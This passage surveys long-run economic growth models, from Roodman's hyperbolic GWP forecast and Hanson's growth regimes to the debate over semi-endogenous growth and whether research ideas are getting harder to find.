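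The shocks greatly affect when output blows up. Roodman ran the fitted model 20 times from the $1.6 billion economy of 10,000 BCE. In one run output reached infinity before 3000 BCE, and in several it had not done so by 5000 CE. But when the fitted model starts from GWP in 2019, the chance that it never blows up is only about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make a blow-up possible instead of inevitable.

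The preferred estimate of B, 0.55, has a standard error of 0.05, and a statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth. The median blow-up year is 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way. This margin reflects only the uncertainty in fitting the equation and assumes the equation is correct. Reasonable changes to the data can shift the date by more than 16 years.

| Series | B | Median blow-up year |
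|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 |

Roodman prefers one figure per decade because booms and recessions, which partly cancel out within a few years, can hide the long-run tendency. That choice alone moves the date by 26 years. In the version with annual data, an economy as small as the one at the start, a million years ago, has only about a 2 percent chance of ever taking off. Either humanity was very lucky or the model leaves out something important, and Roodman thinks the latter is surely true.

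The projected blow-up date depends more on the recent figures than on the ancient ones. Roodman divided the oldest figures by 2.7, made smaller cuts to later ones, and got a median blow-up year of 2050. Multiplying by the same factors gave 2043. If the series stops in 2000, the median is 2031, so 19 more years of data pushed the date back by 16 years. A delay almost as long as the added period is a sign that growth is not accelerating.

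Other fits also show hyperbolic growth, but their blow-up dates vary widely. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses GWP estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, finds a B of 0.5 to 0.75. Extrapolating from growth between about the years 1 and 500 puts the blow-up between 1700 and 2000. Extrapolating from growth between 500 and 1000 puts it at about 2100, and from growth between 1300 and 1950, in the late twentieth century.

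In *Human wealth evolution*, Sibani and Rasmussen (2020) study output per person over eight centuries in three countries. They reason that richer societies spend more on roads, printing and telephones, which help people work together, and this gives an equation close to the hyperbolic one with B = 1. The blow-up dates are 2023 for Sweden, which has already passed, 2026 for the United Kingdom and 2045 for France. The British curve implies that output per person was growing by about 14 percent a year in 2019, far faster than it has ever grown there in modern times.

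### Predicting each figure from the earlier ones

Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. The match is close, but Roodman had fitted the model to the same figures. A stricter test predicts each figure using only earlier data. Roodman fitted the model to the data up to 1700, simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820, and found the percentile at which actual output in 1820 fell. Roodman repeated this for the other dates from 1600 to 2019, 14 in all. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one would not help to predict the next.

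The results form runs of high and low percentiles. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then included the fast growth of the preceding decades. If the model were correct, three given dates would all land above the 90th percentile only once in a thousand times. The four figures since 1990 are all at low percentiles. Growth in the nineteenth century was thus faster than the earlier record implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

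These misses don't rule out a long-run tendency to accelerate, since growth in the nineteenth century was faster than predicted. But they show that the model understates how long an unusual period can last. It treats shocks as independent from one moment to the next, but industrialisation kept growth above the predicted path for about a century.

The recent shortfall is easy to check by hand. Roodman also draws a simple hyperbolic curve without shocks, which reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Those two points imply that B is about 0.56. The same curve gives $79 trillion for 2019, close to the actual $74 trillion. But the time left before a blow-up is 1/(B × g), so with 28 years left the growth rate g should have been

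1 / (0.56 × 28) = 6.4 percent a year.

GWP actually grew by 2.9 percent in 2019 and by about 3.6 percent a year over the preceding decade. The curve fits the level of output but not its growth rate. The 1960 equation had the same problem with population around 1990.

| Period | Actual GWP growth per year | Growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
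| 1990–2010 | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 5.7% |

Very fast growth after the Second World War lifted output above the hyperbolic curve. Growth then settled at about 3.5 percent a year while the curve became steeper, and by 2019 the curve had caught up with output. A forecast that follows the curve from 2019 therefore requires the growth rate to almost double immediately, before any further acceleration.

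## Whether history follows one accelerating curve or several separate regimes

A smooth curve with random shocks fits the nineteenth century badly, because growth stayed above the predicted path for about a hundred years. Growth may instead have jumped a few times from one steady rate to a much higher one. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides the past two million years into three growth regimes: foraging, farming and industry. Each has its own constant growth rate, and growth accelerates only when one regime replaces another.

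Hanson uses DeLong's estimates of world output, with newer population figures for the time before 10,000 BCE. The first model adds up several exponential terms, each like a sector of the economy that grows at its own rate. The slowest-growing term starts out largest, and a faster one can grow for a long time before it noticeably affects the total. Four terms fit the 54 data points with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The four-term model has an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three.

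One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, takes over in 1730 and matches no obvious stage of history. It seems to be there only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry. Hanson therefore prefers a model with three terms, which combines an old sector x and a new sector y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A higher value makes the change of regime sharper, and a value close to 0 makes it very slow. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the change to farming and a = 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers competing with foragers for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

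| Regime | Doubling time | Growth per year | When it became the largest part | Growth of world output under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BCE | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 | over 580-fold by 2000 |

World output has never grown by 11.6 percent a year. Hanson explains this by saying that the change to industry is still under way. In this model, the economy's growth rate is an average of the two sectors' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. The weights are equal in 2020, so growth that year should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at nearly 6 percent. The world economy actually grows at about half that pace. Roodman's curve, which gives 6.4 percent for 2019, is too high by about as much.

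Hanson also refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much output would grow in the twentieth century. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the change to industry to 2060 instead of 2020.

### A fourth regime

To extrapolate, Hanson assumes that the next change will resemble earlier ones. Farming grew 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. If the next regime is faster than industry by a similar factor, the world economy will double every one to two weeks.

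The date is much less certain. One rule assumes that industry will multiply world output by as much as an earlier regime did. This gives 1976 if industry resembles farming and 1996 if it resembles foraging, and both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. A second rule counts doublings of the industrial sector, starting when it becomes the largest part of the economy, and gives 2067 and 2075. Hanson also compares industry with the evolution of animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared. That comparison moves the two rules' dates to 2072 and 2120. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which reasons from the supply and demand of investment, had put a fast regime about a century and a half away. In a later version of the paper on regimes, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new regime within the next century.

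Over a long enough period, Hanson's series of regimes resembles hyperbolic growth. Output grew 480-fold under foraging before growth became 246 times as fast, and 190-fold under farming before growth became 144 times as fast. On average, the growth rate rose roughly as the 0.9 power of output, which corresponds to a feedback exponent B of about 0.9. If the pattern continued, a regime with two-week doublings would last about four months, and the one after it less than a day. The lengths of these regimes have a finite sum, so if the series never ended, output would reach infinity on a definite date, as it would under hyperbolic growth, as Roodman points out.

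Roodman mainly objects that the model has no mechanism. Taken literally, the model implies that the industrial sector already existed among our ape-like ancestors and took two million years to grow to a noticeable size. Hanson suggests instead that a faster regime may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. In one variant, the chance of discovering a new regime is proportional to the size of the economy. A larger economy then leads to faster growth, as in the feedback loop between people and ideas, so the two readings differ mainly in how smoothly growth accelerates.

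### How much anyone knows about growth before 1500

The farming era offers the best test between the two views. Growth should have sped up gradually between about 5000 BCE and 1700 if it was hyperbolic, but kept about the same average rate if farming was a single regime. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel looked for the gradual increase and found very little evidence of it. He tested the strict hyperbolic hypothesis (B = 1), in which the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century.

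Most of the early figures are close to guesses. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. DeLong calculated early output per person from population growth, so errors in population become errors in output, and the output series are not an independent check. Even recent figures can be poor. Garfinkel recalls that in the 1970s, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15 percent.

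The evidence that growth accelerated within the farming era depends especially on the estimate of world population in the year 1, as Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, showed in an exchange with Garfinkel below the post. If population grew fivefold from the year 1 to 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. The standard estimates put that earlier growth at only about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if the population in the year 1 was larger than estimated and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth in the earlier period, which is close enough to 40-fold that errors in the oldest figures could explain the difference. Christiano accepted that the estimate for the year 1 could be wrong by a factor of two, which would remove the evidence for acceleration.

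Genetic data don't solve the problem because they measure effective population size, which depends on genetic diversity, rather than total population. As another commenter pointed out, a tribe that wipes out and replaces its neighbours can raise the total population while lowering the effective one.

Garfinkel also took the population estimates at face value and fitted the growth equation to them, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later figures one at a time. B is not clearly above zero until the data reach about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes the strict hypothesis of B = 1 and leaves exponential growth possible, but the upper end is close to the 0.56 Roodman estimates for population. Giving longer periods more weight makes B positive for most end dates, but this result depends on a single figure for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when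 farming began.

When the data include the last few centuries, B is clearly positive, but Garfinkel objects that a single jump in the growth rate would have the same effect. If an economy does not grow before 1700 and grows by a steady 2 percent afterwards, fitting the equation gives a B well above zero, although growth never accelerates within either period. Kremer's estimate of about 1 for the whole series is therefore weaker evidence for a single accelerating curve than it seems. Roodman thinks Garfinkel takes this too far. Fitting a smooth curve to a jump would leave long runs of errors in the same direction, and Kremer checked whether the errors were independent.

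### The Industrial Revolution as a change of phase

Garfinkel leans towards the view that the Industrial Revolution changed how growth worked, by removing a barrier or starting a new feedback loop. Most prominent economic historians seem to hold some version of this view. Robert Allen's version begins with the expansion of trade, which made wages in England unusually high. England also had cheap coal, so coal-burning machines that replaced workers were profitable there and probably nowhere else. Making and improving these machines then became a source of growth itself and spread to other countries.

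This account explains why the revolution began in such a small place. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, but made little technological progress in the same period. Kremer's model does not require the most populous country to come first, but it does not explain why nearly all the key inventions came from Britain. Something other than population can also hold growth back for decades. South Korea's economy, for example, may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history.

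Garfinkel also doubts that new ideas caused most of the growth before 1700. China's growth between about 200 and 1800 seems to have come largely from new crops, larger markets and farmers turning marshes and hillsides into fields. Early-ripening rice arrived from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and maize and potatoes later came from the Americas. The supply of energy also limited growth until coal removed that limit. Before then, apart from wind and water power, which people could use only on the spot, all energy came from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals.

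Roodman replies that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, since they affect how much a society produces from its inputs. A larger population might well try out more institutions, and others could copy the successful ones. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial societies, including energy, education, finance and attitudes to commerce. Christiano objected that the longer such a list is, the less reason there is to expect a sudden change, unless something made all the items change together. Garfinkel thought they had all changed within a few centuries and some had caused others, but conceded that historians' explanations of how this happened are "never all that satisfying".

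### Where the exchange ended

Roodman's most important reply was that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Growth is hyperbolic whenever B is above zero, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism" and proposed that an estimate of B significantly below 0.5 would count against the hyperbolic hypothesis, given accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic treatment of shocks. The actual data are too poor to apply this standard with any confidence.

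Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, since the output of 1820 was improbable under his own model. He thought there was a significant chance that all of these episodes are in the past.

Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed about whether to favour one accelerating curve or several separate regimes when the data are this poor. Christiano favoured continuous acceleration with a lot of randomness, because it needs fewer parameters and because a sum of three exponentials fits the data after 1500 very badly. Garfinkel gave more weight to historians' accounts and doubted that one equation could cover foraging, farming and industrial economies. Growth during a phase change also doesn't have to look like a sum of exponentials, so the period after 1500 is a better test of Hanson's model than of the general idea of separate regimes.

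The last long exchange was about China, whose population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800. Christiano took this as a sign that China's growth was accelerating too and that it would have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe. Garfinkel attributed the population growth to maize and potatoes, which had opened up poor land to farming. He also cited estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 while real income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the surge looked like a blip, but still thought it quite likely that China would have been growing rapidly again within 500 or 1,000 years. In Roodman's model, the timing of a takeoff varies randomly by about that much. Neither changed his view much. Garfinkel finally called the two readings "at least comparably plausible", and Christiano's conclusion from history about whether an acceleration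 is coming was "maybe, maybe not".

### Newer estimates

Productivity is a more direct measure of new ideas than population, and England has unusually good records. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, mainly from wages and population. When land is fixed, a larger population lowers wages unless productivity rises. Plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown between 1300 and 1630, wages in 1630 would have been higher.

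Bouscasse and colleagues compared the decades just before and after the Black Death and found that wages rose by about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in population. They treat any other change in wages as a change in productivity, after allowing for measurement error. In the fullest version of the model, which also includes capital, productivity growth was zero until about 1600, 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

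These results favour a change of regime, though not decisively. The estimate for the period before 1600 has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point per decade either way, so it cannot rule out the productivity growth of 0.4 percent per decade that Kremer's population data imply between 1200 and 1500. But the later increase is steep for a hyperbola. World output rose about sixfold between 1000 and 1820 in Roodman's series, so with B = 0.55 the growth rate should have risen less than threefold. In England it rose from at most about 1 percent per decade to 5 percent. The comparison is imperfect, because growth may well change more abruptly in the leading country than in the world as a whole. England's growth rate also rose in two separate increases over two centuries, which is slow for a change of regime.

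Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, a change that a growth law with fixed parameters cannot represent. A 1 percent increase in land would have raised output by 0.54 percent before 1760 but by only 0.29 percent in 1860, largely because steam engines ran on coal instead of what the land could grow.

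The English estimates also lower the value of the difficulty parameter β at which Kremer's mechanism stops producing acceleration. That value is 3 with a land share of one-third, but about 1.4 with the English share of 0.7. Roodman cites an estimate of 3.1, above both thresholds, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues from American data for 1930 to 2015. Garfinkel had also warned that Kremer's model may not produce hyperbolic growth if recent data determine its parameters. At such values, Roodman's fuller model, in which output also adds to capital and skills, still either declines or grows to infinity in finite time. It is also unclear whether modern American research is a good guide to how medieval farmers improved their methods.

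For earlier periods, archaeologists use radiocarbon dates as a rough index of population, on the assumption that more people leave more charcoal and bones. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, built such indexes for eight regions. The main upward shift came around 8500 BCE in the Middle East, 4400 BCE in Europe, 3800 BCE in East Asia and 350 BCE in Australia, where people did not farm. The statistical method assumes exactly one break in each region, so finding one is not evidence of separate regimes. More interestingly, growth tended to rise with population during these expansions, as it did worldwide between 1650 and 1970. Growth also came in waves, ten of them in Europe. This history gives some support to both views, because the bursts came at different times in different places, as separate regimes would suggest, but each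 had the feedback that an accelerating curve requires.

Other archaeological work is hard to reconcile with Hanson's farming regime. In Hanson's model, a new sector grows at its own fast rate from the start, even while it is too small to affect the total, so early farmers should have multiplied much faster than foragers. But *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that the first farmers of the Fertile Crescent multiplied at rates very similar to those of hunter-gatherers in western North America. *A model of long-term population growth with an application to Central West Argentina* likewise reports periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, regardless of how people got their food, with declines and long plateaus in between.

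Growth within a regime may not be exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) proposes that productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, so its percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises (B = −1). In the long historical data, productivity follows a series of straight lines that become steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and all the acceleration comes from these breaks. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared the additive and exponential models across countries and periods. The additive model came out ahead even when they assigned it a low prior probability. This counts against a smooth acceleration of productivity within modern times, but the test compared additive growth with exponential growth, and a hyperbola for total world output could still hold over longer periods.

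### Observations that could separate the two readings

Better estimates of growth in the farming era would help most in deciding between one curve and several regimes. If productivity or population in several large regions grew clearly faster in the thousand years before 1500 than around 3000 BCE, a single farming regime would be hard to defend. Growth rates that stayed flat on average, with temporary surges, would favour separate regimes. England is only one case, so a comparable productivity series for China would be especially useful.

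Some apparently relevant evidence fits both a single accelerating curve and a series of separate regimes. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established 5,000 years ago, and he takes finds of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected as support for his model. But a hyperbola would also produce a long, gradual build-up.

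A future change of regime might be easier to diagnose, because on Hanson's reading the next regime should exist as a small, fast-growing sector before world growth changes. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double, so journals may have been an early sign of the industrial regime. For AI, Christiano considers an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. When it reached a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to growth, and a year or two later about 10. World growth would change quickly, but anyone who measured the automated sector separately could see the change coming.

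### A date or only a possibility

Extrapolating a single accelerating curve gives a date, such as Roodman's median of 2047, although that date moves by decades depending on the data used. If history is a series of separate regimes, the next change can be dated only if the gaps between changes follow a pattern, and there have been only two changes from which to infer one. Garfinkel still thinks that two past jumps would justify a better-than-even chance of at least one more, at an unspecified time.

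The estimated chance of a new growth regime in the next century depends heavily on whether one measures the past in years or in doublings of output. Hanson's series has two regime changes in two million years, which implies about one chance in 10,000 per century. But world output doubled only about 27 times in that period, so there was one change for every 13 or 14 doublings. At 3 percent growth, output doubles a little over four times a century, which makes the chance of a change roughly one in four. Christiano prefers to count in doublings because past accelerations seem to have come faster when the economy was growing faster. This is reasonable if growth creates the conditions for a new regime, but two changes are too few to show that it does.

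Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, thinks Hanson's extrapolation would be a reasonable replacement if the single curve turned out to be wrong. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he points out that this extrapolation also implies a dramatic acceleration this century. The argument from history would be somewhat weaker, because there is no strong reason to expect regimes to follow a regular pattern. The theoretical case that AI could speed up growth would remain, because it rests on models of how ideas and output are produced and does not require past growth to fit a smooth curve.

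## Why growth in rich countries has been steady since the nineteenth century

Economists developed most of their models of ideas and output to explain growth in modern rich countries, where the growth rate has changed very little. In *AI in Research & Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones puts US income per person at 18 to 20 times its 1870 level, which implies growth of about 1.9 percent a year. Davidson considers the Great Depression the only real exception to this trend, though growth has been less regular in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

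Over those 150 years Americans adopted electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones, and none of them moved growth away from 2 percent for long. Perhaps even a great invention is small compared with the rest of the economy. Charles Jones raises the more pessimistic possibility that growth would have slowed without these inventions. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because nobody can observe a twentieth century without electricity, so an answer requires a theory of where growth comes from.

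### Solow's constant rate of progress

Robert Solow's model from the 1950s shows why investment in machines cannot sustain growth by itself. Suppose that output per worker is the cube root of the number of machines per worker, that people invest 20 percent of output, and that 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. With one machine per worker, output is 1. Investment of 0.2 exceeds wear of 0.05, so the economy grows. With 8 machines per worker, output is 2, and investment and wear are both 0.4, so growth stops. If people invest 45 percent of output instead, growth stops at 27 machines per worker and an output of 3. Investing more makes people richer, but each extra machine adds less than the one before, and eventually all investment goes into replacing old machines.

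This is why Solow had to assume a fixed rate of technical progress. If better technology makes each worker 2 percent more effective every year, output per person eventually grows by 2 percent a year too. Most of the projections of world output to 2100 that Davidson examined make the same assumption, so they are not independent evidence that growth will stay steady.

### Romer's exact parameter

In 1990 Paul Romer made technology a product of research. In the idea production function, dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), Romer's version sets λ to 1 and β to 0:

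dA/dt = δ × L × A,

where A is the stock of ideas and L is now the number of researchers, not the whole population. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ × L. A fixed number of researchers thus raises the stock of ideas by the same percentage every year, no matter how much people have already discovered. Romer knew that unlimited growth depended on this assumption, and thought that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities running out, as Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) recount in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*.

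Growth is steady in this model only if β is exactly zero. Suppose the number of researchers is fixed and ideas initially grow by 2 percent a year. If β is 0.05, growth slows to 1 percent after 1,000 years. If β is −0.05, the stock of ideas becomes infinite after 1,000 years. Solow complained about this knife-edge problem, but it is less serious over shorter periods. With β at 0.05, growth would have slowed only from 2 to about 1.7 percent over the 150 years of the American record.

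The rise in the number of researchers is a bigger problem for the model, which makes growth proportional to that number. American research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. The model therefore predicts that an economy that was growing by 2 percent a year then would be growing by 40 percent a year now, but productivity growth has slowed instead.

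### Letting ideas get harder to find

Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that β is above zero, so that each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, derives the consequences in a few lines. Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = δ × L^λ / A^β.

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λ × n. The bottom grows at β × g. Setting these equal gives the long-run growth rate:

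g = λ × n / β.

With λ = 1, n = 3 percent and β = 3, ideas grow by 1 percent a year. At that rate, the stock of ideas doubles in 70 years. After it doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 2³ = 8 times as many researchers. A research workforce that grows by 3 percent a year becomes about eight times as large over those 70 years.

In this theory, any value of β above zero gives steady growth in the long run. The economy also returns to its long-run growth rate on its own. If ideas in the example were growing by 2 percent a year, the difficulty of research, A^β, would grow by 6 percent and research effort by only 3 percent, so growth would slow. If ideas were growing by 0.5 percent, research effort would grow faster than the difficulty, and growth would speed up. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth because growth comes from research within the model, but its long-run rate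 depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which the model takes as given. As in Kremer's model, the relevant researchers are all those whose ideas a country can use, including those in other countries.

A one-time increase in research raises growth substantially but temporarily. If a government doubles the number of researchers overnight, and the number then grows by 3 percent a year as before, growth of ideas jumps from 1 to 2 percent. It falls to 1.5 percent after 14 years and keeps approaching 1 percent, and the stock of ideas ends up 26 percent larger than it would have been. If β were only 0.2 and long-run growth still 1 percent, the fall to 1.5 percent would take about 200 years. Policy can therefore make people permanently richer without changing the long-run growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a newer model that adds research to Solow's framework,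 has the same property.

Critics of Romer's model can raise the knife-edge objection against this one too, because it needs the number of researchers to grow at a constant percentage rate. Jones replies that populations naturally grow in proportion to their size, since cells divide and people have children. There is no similar reason for ideas or machines to do so. Jones's reply makes sense biologically, but people can decide how many children to have, and the population growth rate has changed a great deal.

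### The evidence that research has become less productive

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests whether β is zero by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the effective number of researchers. The number of researchers is estimated as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. If β were zero, the ratio of productivity growth to researchers would stay constant, but it fell sharply in nearly every case the paper examined.

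The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This growth of 35 percent a year held steady for decades, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, an increase of about 7 percent a year. With λ = 1, β is the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of productivity, so for chips it is 7/35, or 0.2. The same method gives about 3 for the American economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but they have the lowest β of these cases because the number of transistors grew much faster than research did. If the whole economy had a β of 0.2, research growth of 3 percent a year would sustain idea growth of 15 percent a year.

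The studies of single products also count against a rival group of theories, because they find that β is above zero for individual crops and for chips. In these theories, β is zero within each product line, but the number of product lines grows, so the extra researchers are spread across more lines and growth stays steady even though total research keeps rising. Davidson discusses a 2020 version by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which market incentives create new firms at just the rate needed for steady growth, without requiring any parameter to take an exact value. Oddly, this version implies that the number of firms must grow faster than the population, and that output would reach infinity in finite time if a government banned new firms.

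### Challenges to the evidence

The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find depends partly on measuring progress in percentages. An essay in an OECD book considers crop yields that rise by the same amount each year while research effort stays constant, which is the case β = 1 in the idea production function. The growth rate falls from 1.5 to 1 percent, so Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas have become harder to find, while others would say that researchers are achieving as much as ever. The objection to the wording is fair, but a constant number of researchers still can't sustain steady growth in this case, because a fixed yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. For the whole economy, β is 3, which means that even fixed gains have become harder to achieve.

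A rise in the number of researchers can also overstate the rise in research effort. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the most able people go into research first, so the average ability of researchers falls as the profession expands. They estimate that this fall is large enough to explain much of the apparent decline in research productivity. That part of the decline would end when the share of people in research stopped rising.

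This greatly affects predictions of long-run growth. Suppose the effective number of researchers grew by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3, while ideas still grew by 1 percent. Then β would be 1.5 instead of 3. If population growth of 1 percent a year were eventually the only source of new researchers, ideas would grow by 0.67 percent a year instead of 0.33.

Fort and colleagues question whether productivity growth is a good measure of ideas. If farmers are slow to adopt an excellent new seed, for example, yields may stagnate even though the research succeeded. They matched American patents since 1977 to census records of all private firms with employees, and looked separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research than before tended to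 get 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase in spending tended to bring 4.8 percent more. Patents per dollar fell among publicly traded companies, but these companies account for a shrinking share of patents.

To check whether firms were simply patenting smaller ideas, Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. These also rose relative to research spending, roughly threefold by Asterisk's account. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken over the four decades, though growth from other sources did, especially after 2002. Asterisk suggests that markets have become worse at shifting business towards the most productive firms, but has no clear explanation of why.

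These results are hard to reconcile with a β of 3, but they can be reconciled with semi-endogenous growth. If patents count new ideas, the idea production function with λ = 1 implies that patents per researcher are proportional to A^(1−β), so they stay constant if β is 1 and rise if β is between 0 and 1. Long-run growth still depends on a growing research effort for any β above zero. Population growth of 1 percent a year would sustain idea growth of 2 percent if β is 0.5, six times as much as if β is 3. The main uncertainty is whether patents measure new ideas well enough. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that ideas outside the patent system might matter more for growth and might have become harder to find. They also suggest that firms may now learn less from one another's ideas, which would hold back growth in much the same way.

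### Where the 2 percent came from

If β is 3, population growth explains only a small part of US economic growth. Jones roughly estimates how much each source contributed to the growth of US income per person since 1950.

| Source | Percentage points per year | Why it cannot last forever |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling per worker | 0.5 | People can spend only part of their lives at school |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
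| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | Growth from this source ends when nothing is wasted |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| A growing population | 0.3 | It lasts as long as the population grows |

The last two rows add up to 1 percent, the growth rate of ideas in the earlier example. In Jones's calculation, the number of researchers grew by about 3 percent a year. A larger labour force contributed 1 point of this, and a rising share of workers in research contributed 2 points. If population growth of 1 percent a year were the only remaining source of growth, income per person would grow by about 0.3 percent a year.

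Some of the figures are weak. Jones calls the 0.3 points for better use of talent very uncertain, and that estimate comes mainly from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. The split between research and population depends on assuming that λ/β is one-third. Official statistics also probably miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of company. Still, at least one of the temporary sources of growth has clearly faded. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but the shares of young Americans who finish high school and college have been roughly flat since the 1990s.

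Better-educated researchers could replace additional researchers only if education could improve without limit. In a model by the economist Robert Lucas, education can improve this way because people learn in proportion to what their parents know. Jones points out that this would require a child whose parents have twice the skills to learn twice as much from each hour at school, and that there is essentially no evidence for this.

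This account explains how research could grow so much without making income grow faster, but it is less convincing on why total growth stayed so close to 2 percent. Several temporary sources of growth, each with its own history, would have had to add up to roughly the same rate for a very long time. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of income, but also suspects that the steady period is a transition between faster and slower growth. If so, 150 years of stability is weaker evidence about the next century than it appears.

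### The demographic transition

Semi-endogenous growth theory takes population growth as given, whereas in Kremer's loop more output produced more people. The two are compatible because the loop ended when richer families in the leading economies began to have fewer children. This was part of the demographic transition, the change from high to low birth and death rates.

Economists have modelled the fall in births in different ways. In a 2001 model by Charles Jones, people have fewer children once their income is high enough. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster technological progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. In both models, growth accelerates and then becomes roughly steady.

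After the transition, extra output still bought machines, but machines such as tractors can't invent things, according to Slate Star Codex. The growth rate of research, n, had previously risen with output, which made economic growth accelerate. Once n no longer depended on output, economic growth could settle at λ × n / β. Growth continued because the number of researchers kept increasing.

Davidson dates the end of accelerating growth to about 1880, while Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex dates it to 1960. Davidson uses birth rates in the leading economies, including Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States. Alexander uses growth in world population and output, which kept accelerating until about 1960 because much of the world went through the demographic transition later. He also notes that the old trend ended around 1900 in Britain, so the disagreement is mostly about which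 data series to use.

The earlier date is probably more relevant to the supply of new ideas, because most inventions came from the leading economies. The later date is the right one for a forecast based on gross world product (GWP). Davidson finds that models with the old loop overpredict growth in output per person in the leading countries from about 1900, and growth in GWP from about 1960. We would expect that order if the transition caused the break, since it reached the leading countries first.

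### What happens if the population shrinks

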